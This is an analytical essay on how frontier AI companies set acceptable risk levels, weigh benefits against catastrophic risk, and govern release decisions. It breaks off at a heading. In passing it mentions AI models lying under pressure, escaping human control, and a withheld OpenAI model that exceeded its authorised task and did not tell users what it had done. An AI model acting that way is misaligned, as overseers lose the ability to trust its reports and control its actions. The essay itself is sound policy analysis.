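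For a single company, the marginal argument holds only under fairly narrow conditions. The same attackers must be able to get equally useful help elsewhere, ideally from a model that nobody can withdraw, such as one with open weights. A competitor's expected release is a weaker justification, because the competitor may be expecting the same of the company. The company's release must not prompt others to hurry or to drop their safeguards. The danger must also be one that attackers could cause just as easily with another model, as in many kinds of misuse. A model that might escape human control adds to the danger whatever models competitors have.

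Even when all this is true, the argument shows only that one company cannot remove the risk by acting alone. It does not show that the total risk is acceptable, and it no longer applies if the companies can agree to hold back together or a government can make them.

### Weighing risk against benefit case by case

The last rule sets no upper limit on risk. Leaders compare the harm a model might do with the good they expect from it, and go ahead if the good outweighs the harm. Google's 2018 AI principles included a version of this rule for applications with a material risk of harm, which the company would pursue only where it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks".

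Balancing takes account of a model's benefits, which the other rules can miss. A model that speeds up the search for new medicines may justify a risk that a slightly better chatbot would not. A company can also count a reduction in one danger against an increase in another. Risk managers call this "globally at least equivalent", and it would favour a model that helps attackers a little and defenders a lot. A ceiling can also allow for benefits, but only if somebody sets it higher for that reason beforehand.

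The weakness of balancing risks against benefits is that the company does it after building the model, when it usually wants to release it. Estimates of both risks and benefits are uncertain, so the company can be too optimistic about both. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026) that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so if the release matters enough. That may be too cynical about any particular decision, but it is a good reason not to rely on balancing alone. Even when the expected benefits outweigh the risks, the people who would die in an attack may not be the ones who benefit.

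### Where current company rules fall

OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework sets a limit on acceptable risk but does not express it as a probability. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The framework describes tiers based on what a model can do, such as automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems, and otherwise relies on a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

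The framework also calls for safety margins. It gives the example of OpenAI, which has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This partly addresses a complaint by Ziosi and colleagues, who found a month earlier that companies often omit such margins. But the margin in the example applies to what a model can do. The framework does not specify how far below the acceptable level the residual risk should be, which would be hard to do without a number for that level.

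OpenAI promises to document why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer valid. This record could be more useful than the word "acceptable" because it gives people something specific to check later.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies mainly on balancing, with each Risk Report weighing risks against benefits. Anthropic must also state the absolute risk that remains from each type of threat. It may also make a marginal argument, that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. If it does so while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the expected benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When a marginal argument plays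 a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

These are serious demands, and the policy also requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose significant absolute risk. But the policy defines a marginal argument in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether those risks are unavoidable is often disputed, since competitors may be watching Anthropic to decide what they can get away with.

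Google DeepMind is harder to place because its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case can be used with any of the four rules, since somebody still has to define "safe enough". The February 2025 version also warned that Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

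### How Anthropic gave up its ceiling

Anthropic originally committed to pause and later promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Together, these commitments amounted to a ceiling on absolute risk, but Anthropic did not put a number on it.

The promise had an exception, which grew over time. According to GovAI, the policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

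Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the promise. The main reason was a collective-action problem, in which parties each acting sensibly alone produce a result that none of them wants. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to *TIME*, questioning unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

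Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Meanwhile, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Later thresholds might also require protections that looked impossible for one company to achieve, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND described as "currently not possible".

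The old rule had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a strong argument against the old rule, and it applies to any ceiling that a company enforces on itself.

The collective-action argument is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier of AI development, a claim that is difficult to test and that Anthropic has an incentive to believe. GovAI accepts that the problem is real but adds that if only collective action can solve it, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

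#### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. Stricter measures, including security against theft by governments, are now mostly recommendations.

Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, in two cases that depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

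Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot show that every competitor is careful. The old exception covered much the same case, but Anthropic would have had to invoke it openly and explain why, whereas now it can go ahead without doing so. GovAI describes the change as a reversal of the starting point: Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and might weaken them if others fell short, but it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

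#### The charge of a broken promise

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, including how much to support the company. Some of the evidence comes from statements by Anthropic's staff. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

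Habryka and Mowshowitz object that Anthropic gained trust from a promise to stop that it was never likely to keep, and that future promises from Anthropic or anyone else will now be less credible. They do not want Anthropic to stop merely because it once promised to, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks dropping it was right. Mowshowitz sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood Anthropic to say that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did.

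Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy was never unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its text had warned this might happen if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that it was easy to mistake the policy for a binding promise. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky argues more broadly that nobody knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely in advance. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Hubinger maintained that he had only said where the policy drew its lines, not that they would never move.

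The reply is correct about the text but does not fully answer the charge. Anthropic did not invoke the second version's exception, and it removed the promise before the situation it feared had arisen. A general right to revise a policy is also a poor defence when employees have been telling outsiders that the policy binds the company. But leaving the promise in the policy when the leadership no longer intended to honour it would have misled people further.

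GovAI came to a similar view after a negative first reaction. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred that the company change its promise openly rather than break it. But it expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have drawn far more public attention than publishing a Risk Report that shows high risk. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single step sets off an alarm.

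Anthropic could still pause after giving up the promise. Since April its policy has stated that it may hold back in other circumstances too, and in November 2026 it delayed a training run and paused general release of its new frontier models. Mowshowitz had pledged to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. The November decisions may or may not meet that condition, but they are evidence against the idea that Anthropic would go ahead whatever the risk. Outsiders can rely on them less than on a working risk ceiling, because Anthropic chose when to stop and can choose when to resume.

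### OpenAI's exception for careless competitors

OpenAI wrote its own exception into its 2025 Preparedness Framework, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

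OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's old one in one important way, because a competitor's expected model is not enough to trigger it. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the careless developer, which should limit a race to the bottom. But the comparison is only with that developer, so if its safeguards are almost worthless, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still meet the requirement.

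The exception therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, which considers only the risk that one company's change would add. It has the same weakness as in the example of the five companies, because each could conclude that its own change would make no meaningful difference while the combined effect could still be large. OpenAI also takes competitors into account without using the exception. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the evidence on risk, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to announce when it lowers its requirements under the exception, but the framework doesn't require an announcement for this routine comparison, so a competitor's carelessness could influence a decision without the public being told.

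## Estimating the benefits and weighing them against the risk

AI companies have put far more work into estimating risks than benefits. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 covers benefits in about four of its roughly 100 pages and states its risk-benefit determination in two sentences.

Companies claim direct gains to users and to science, extra safety from having a careful company among the leading developers, and gains to the company itself. Someone judging on society's behalf should count the direct gains, and also the safety gains once the company has subtracted any harm it does in getting them. They should leave out most of the company's own gains.

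### What counts as a benefit to society

Examples of direct benefits are easy to find, but their total is hard to estimate. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes examples from the foreword to Anthropic's Public Benefit Report of October 2026. Claude designed new protein binders, which are molecules that attach to a chosen protein. An International Rescue Committee team in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Turning such examples into an estimate would require finding out, for instance, how many lives the dashboards saved and whether the team could have built them with another company's model.

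The economists Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, with three colleagues, modelled AI's effect on the US economy for the Anthropic Institute, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32.4% higher in the extreme one. They do not offer these as forecasts, and the highest figure is about twenty times the lowest. The scenarios cover AI as a whole, so a company deciding whether to release one model cannot tell from them how much of the gain depends on releasing it now.

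Benefits may also arrive much later than the risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI's biggest humanitarian gains to come from biomedicine, through more candidate drugs, better ones and new kinds of therapy. He adds that a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators, and that without reform AI will overload them. If he is right about the bottleneck, releasing a model six months sooner may speed up a cure by much less than six months, while the risk of misuse begins on the day of release.

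A company's revenue is usually a poor measure of what society gains. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million for a model that saves it $3 million. Society is $3 million better off, less the cost of running the model. The $1 million is the company's share of that gain, so adding it to the savings would count it twice. If the hospital would otherwise have bought an equally good model from a rival at the same price, the company still earns its $1 million, but society gains nothing from the sale.

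Companies can easily blur this line. Where Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a full benefits analysis, it allows the analysis to include "considerations related to our mission". A company that believes its mission depends on its commercial success could count almost any gain of its own as such a consideration.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

In February, Anthropic considered only the benefits it adds by building some of the world's most capable models, and left out those the AI industry would provide anyway. It said it can put extra effort into especially beneficial uses (such as life sciences and education), make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, and inform the public and governments about what AI can do.

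The argument about safety practices is the most developed. A technique that works in a laboratory may be too slow or expensive for a company with products to sell. Anthropic reasons that the best way to make such techniques faster and cheaper is to use them itself while competing, and that rivals will then be more willing to copy them and governments more willing to require them. Anthropic can inform the world even if no one copies it, but it thinks people take it more seriously because of the models it builds.

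Most of the evidence in the February report describes what Anthropic has done, such as publishing research methods, supporting a California safety law and giving nonprofits discounts of 70–75%. The report also states that more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's connectors to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. Anthropic did not estimate what those scientists achieved with them, how much its methods had lowered the chance of a catastrophe, or what the world would lose if the company fell behind.

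Some outside evidence suggests that rivals copy safety policies, but mostly in a weak form. Anthropic was the first to adopt a responsible scaling policy, and by 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%. Anthropic cannot take all the credit for the spread, because the frameworks followed an international summit in Seoul.

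Staying at the frontier also does harm. Other developers train their models on the output of Anthropic's models, use Claude in their own research and pick up Anthropic's ideas, and Anthropic's success attracts investment to the whole field. Mowshowitz adds that competitors, OpenAI in particular, push harder when they are behind. All this speeds up the arrival of powerful AI, which may come before anyone knows how to control it. In February Anthropic treated acceleration as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding that risks were low. It would have been more natural to subtract the harm of acceleration from the benefits of being at the frontier, since both result from Anthropic's position there.

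With that caveat, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because it kept the company in a position to do "a number of potentially beneficial activities". The reasoning holds if the risks really are very low, since even a modest benefit would then be enough. But the argument is about the company's position and not about any particular model, so any release that keeps Anthropic competitive would pass, whatever the model could do.

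When Anthropic decides whether to release a single model, the relevant benefit is the competitive position it would lose by delaying or restricting that model. This loss may be quite small. Anthropic held back general release of Claude Mythos Preview for an extended period in 2026, and in August Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic probably had the most capable models in the world.

#### The August determination

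In February, Anthropic wrote that the benefits section might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose, and that it might then discuss the benefits in more detail. By August it had raised several of its risk ratings. It reached the same conclusion but acknowledged that the balance could shift as its systems became more capable, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

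Anthropic did change its list of benefits. According to Mowshowitz, it now cited the delay to Mythos Preview, its refusal to let customers use its models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its opposition to a federal law that would override state AI laws. These are better evidence than discounts for nonprofits, because each probably required the company to give something up. But the list still includes no estimate of how much good this conduct did. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of the claims but thinks Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about the conclusion. He thinks much depends on how the company will act in future, since the point of staying at the frontier is to be there when it matters.

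Amodei has defended Anthropic in much the same way. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had criticised the company for, among other things, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including very aggressive biological filters and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these choices. Costly choices are good evidence that a company is sincere, but it can still be wrong about whether its presence makes the race safer.

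### xAI's exception for expected benefits

xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It set two numerical tests for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. But xAI also allowed that the expected benefits of a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example was a model with a high risk of some kinds of cyber misuse that helps defenders more than attackers.

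The example is sensible. A benchmark measures a model's answers, which are only loosely related to deaths or damage, and a company that followed the score blindly could withhold a model that would make hospitals safer. But xAI did not give a method for applying the exception or say by how much the benefits had to outweigh the risks, so an outsider who saw a model fail the test could not tell whether xAI would release it.

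xAI's framework, which took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026), requires risk to be acceptable, with a safety margin, before the company goes ahead. Its rules for accepting risk make no exception for benefits. However, the framework doesn't define "acceptable" numerically, so benefits could still influence what level of risk xAI considers acceptable.

### The break-even probability

Anyone who claims that benefits outweigh risks has implicitly set a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose that going ahead brings society a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if disaster strikes, and that the probability of disaster is p. The expected gain is

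(1 − p) × B − p × L

Going ahead is worthwhile if p is below B / (B + L). When the loss is far larger than the benefit, this limit is very close to B / L.

Anthropic has given a rough idea of L for biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, the company estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If the figure is $200 billion, dividing it by 1% gives an L of $20 trillion. If releasing a model this year rather than next would bring society $20 billion in benefits, the break-even probability is $20 billion divided by $20 trillion, or 1 in 1,000.

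Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At ten times the damage, L rises from $20 trillion to $200 trillion, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 10,000. If a model has a 5 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the smaller loss gives an expected damage of $10 billion, which is less than the $20 billion benefit, so the release passes. The larger loss gives an expected damage of $100 billion, five times the benefit, so the release fails.

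The probabilities are even less certain than the losses. For a catastrophe with a novel weapon, Anthropic cites estimates ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and Mowshowitz thinks even the higher one is too low. If the model raised this risk by a tenth for a year and L were $200 trillion, the expected damage would be about $100 million at the low end of the range and $40 billion at the high end. With $20 billion in benefits, the release would be clearly worthwhile at the low end and a bad mistake at the high end. Doing this calculation would not remove the uncertainty, but the company would at least have to disclose which end of the range it believes. Outsiders have little other information to judge by, since all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

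A company also needs to measure benefits and harms against the same baseline. In the earlier example of marginal risk, eight in ten attackers could get equally good help from a rival's model. If eight in ten ordinary users could too, the company is responsible for only a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of the harm, and the break-even probability doesn't change. A company that counts only its marginal risk but claims the whole benefit makes the ratio of benefit to risk look five times better than it is.

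The alternative to a full release is usually a delayed or restricted release, so B should also exclude any benefits that those options would still provide. For example, giving a model first to the people who defend power stations might provide most of the defensive benefit at a fraction of the risk, in which case only the remaining benefit would count in favor of a full release.

### Formal models of the largest gamble

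Dollar figures become hard to interpret when everyone could die. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of the economists behind the 2030 scenarios, modeled this case in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of human extinction. Society chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off permanently.

Jones assumes that people today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of death, an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption, so the gamble is worth taking. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop taking the gamble once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

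How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer.

| Value of an extra dollar once consumption has doubled | How long to run AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half (logarithmic utility) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| One quarter | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
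| One eighth | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The technology is the same in every row. People who never tire of getting richer accept a one in three chance of extinction, while people whose desire for more wealth fades faster stop using the AI within a few years. The result also depends on the yearly risk. If it were 2%, the expected loss from another year of AI would be 12%, more than the 10% gain, and society should never switch the AI on.

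Longer lives affect the acceptable risk of extinction more than greater wealth does. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises to roughly 25–30%, even with the steeper curvatures. Curvature hardly matters in this case because people are risking years of life to gain more years of life, whereas additional wealth is worth less to people the more they have.

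In a post that Davis quotes, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A 10% risk would be acceptable in the first row of the table or if AI doubled lifespans, but far too high in the second and third rows. So two people could agree on Hubinger's estimate and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

#### Paying to reduce the risk

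Jones's 2024 model takes the yearly risk as given. Amodei objects to this assumption, arguing that the danger depends on how developers behave. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones lets society spend money to reduce the risk. He starts from COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He also uses how much Americans value small reductions in their chance of dying, about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of income a year.

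Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, about $300 billion for the United States, could be justified even if future generations are given no weight. This conclusion requires that the spending reduces the risk, and nobody has good data on how much it would. Still, the paper reveals a gap in the companies' determinations. Anthropic asked whether its benefits justified its risks, but the answer could be yes even if the company was spending far too little on reducing those risks.

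#### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches the most permissive figure, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The condition is ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone permanently the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Going ahead would raise average life expectancy as long as

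(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance of extinction below about 97%.

The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%, and four years would give 9%. Bostrom's fuller models also account for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, for the quality of life as well as its length, and for people who care less about the distant future. For many parameter settings, he advises moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

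A company could not use the 97% figure to defend releasing a model a few months early. The figure compares having superintelligence with never having it, and an early release changes at most when superintelligence arrives. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of the world's population. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, getting superintelligence a year sooner could save at most those people, so it would not be worth adding one percentage point to the chance of killing everyone.

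### Whose gains and whose losses

Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and including them makes L vastly larger. Bostrom did include them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that, from a utilitarian standpoint, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers' conclusions differ mostly because the earlier one counts future people.

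Some philosophers argue that a person who never exists loses nothing, so only existing people have a moral claim. Others doubt that anyone can foresee whether the distant future will be good. Both positions are respectable, but a company that relies on either is settling an old dispute on everyone's behalf and should at least admit that its conclusion depends on that choice.

Totals also don't show who bears the risk among people now alive. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to every life. Someone with 10 years left would gain years on average if the risk of extinction were below 67%, while someone with 60 years left would lose years on average if it were above 25%. The economic gains could also be uneven. In the extreme scenario by Korinek, Jones and their colleagues, the economy gains enormously, but wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI,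 and unemployment among those workers reaches 17.9%. As a remedy, the economists suggest transferring about 9% of GDP, a scale for which they find no precedent.

A project passes a cost-benefit test if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the winners pay no compensation. Governments accept this when they build roads, partly because people who lose from one project tend to gain from another and voters can remove the government. Neither reason applies well to a company whose error could kill people who never used its product or agreed to the risk.

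### Why the most optimistic company decides

The arithmetic so far applies to a single decision-maker, but several companies make similar judgements about similar models, and one release is enough to expose everyone to the danger.

Suppose that five companies each have a model that would do more harm than good if released. Each company studies the evidence honestly and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one harmful release is about 41%. To reduce that chance to 10%, each company's chance of error would have to fall to about 2%.

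Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish their work. If each follows their own judgement, the most optimistic scientist decides for the whole group, however cautious the others are. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because estimates of the value of acting vary, and the person with the highest estimate has often made the largest error in that direction.

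The 41% figure assumes that the companies make mistakes independently. AI companies train their models in similar ways and use some of the same tests, so they will often make the same mistake. This lowers the chance that at least one of them errs, to 10% if their judgements always coincide, but when one company is wrong, the others probably are too.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot, each should require a stronger case for acting than someone deciding alone would need, or defer to the group's view. An AI company following this advice would treat a competitor's decision to hold back a similar model as evidence about whether to release its own.

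A company that sees its own lead as a benefit to the world will find it hard to treat a rival's restraint as a warning, because doing so means giving up a chance to get ahead. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, Axios quoted the view that Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) because it had not committed to an internal pause.

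Amodei proposes letting governments block a model if outside testing leads them to judge its risks unacceptable, which would take the final decision away from the most optimistic company. A regulator with this power can be too cautious and keep a useful model from people who need it. Partly for that reason, he would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

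## Who makes the decision and who can overrule it

OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on most decisions to accept a risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that authority with one other officer. Other people advise beforehand or learn of the decision afterwards, and a few can reverse it. How effective their powers are depends on what they know, when they learn it and what they would lose by acting.

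### OpenAI: a committee advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI set out its procedure in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, and its newer Frontier Governance Framework still refers readers to the 2025 document. Staff first test a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then either determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

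If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the residual risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose changes. Under the framework, its recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

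The chief executive or a designee receives the recommendation, accepts the residual risk and decides whether to go ahead. Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members to one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who objects too often might not be reappointed.

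The group still has some influence. OpenAI documents its reasoning, so a chief executive who overrides a warning leaves evidence of having done so.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. The committee dates from May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who therefore helped oversee his own work. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder reported that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or require a different one.

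OpenAI strengthened the committee's position when it restructured in October 2025. Its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California kept the committee under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in.

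At OpenAI, employees far below the chief executive can stop a training run. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Stopping is therefore the default, and nobody has to persuade the chief executive first. However, these rules cover emergencies and don't specify who decides whether a run should start or resume. In September, OpenAI was still writing a framework for the safety documentation it wanted before frontier training continued.

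Outsiders rarely learn which of these people decided the outcome. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had fallen short on staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision is good evidence that safety objections can prevail at OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the advisory group persuaded Altman, whether the board committee intervened, or whether Altman needed persuading.

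Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began assessing the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under European rules, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, also oversees severe risks. Better information could make the existing veto more useful, as long as the board committee receives it before a release.

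### Anthropic: two executives approve and the board hears afterwards

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment as well. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

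Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on individual models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it and makes sure it has enough money and staff. Risk managers usually separate the people who take decisions (the "first line") from the people who advise and challenge them (the "second line"). Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the officer belonged to. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone with that background understands the evidence and can get things done, but is hardly independent of the company's success.

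The two companies also differ in who can change the rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, as it does for models. At Anthropic, the two executives propose changes and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. Anthropic's directors therefore had to approve the February 2026 rewrite that removed the promise to keep risks below acceptable levels. They had to consult the trust first, but it could not veto the rewrite.

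#### When the board and the trust must approve

Anthropic's executives can proceed alone unless a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In that case, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

A stronger check makes sense here because a marginal argument can justify a high absolute risk, and executives who feel they are losing a race will find it especially convincing. Requiring approval also puts the burden on the people who want to proceed, because the report is not approved if the board or the trust does nothing.

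The policy doesn't define a "major role" or name anyone to judge whether an argument plays one. The executives who approve the report can avoid the extra step by relying on a low estimate of absolute risk. Anthropic rated all its risks "low" or lower in February and August 2026, and a company with such ratings has little need for an argument about marginal risk. Models also come out between the reports that the board and the trust would approve, which appear every three to six months.

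#### The trust and outside review

Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the trust the power to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also gave the trust regular briefings. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and those involved in the review must have no close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require.

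The trust can also trigger a review indirectly, by declaring that the public version of a report leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. If the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic must then obtain a full outside review. The board or either of the two executives can make the same declaration.

A review requested by the trust may be private, and the policy does not require Anthropic to announce the request. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude from the lack of an announcement that the trust has never requested a review. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's reports, but they do not show that the trust asked for them.

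A review may come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the executives may already have approved the report. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the trust consider a report. Until reviews are finished that early, a critical review can mainly inform the next decision or persuade the company to reopen the last one.

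### The other companies, and what a good score means

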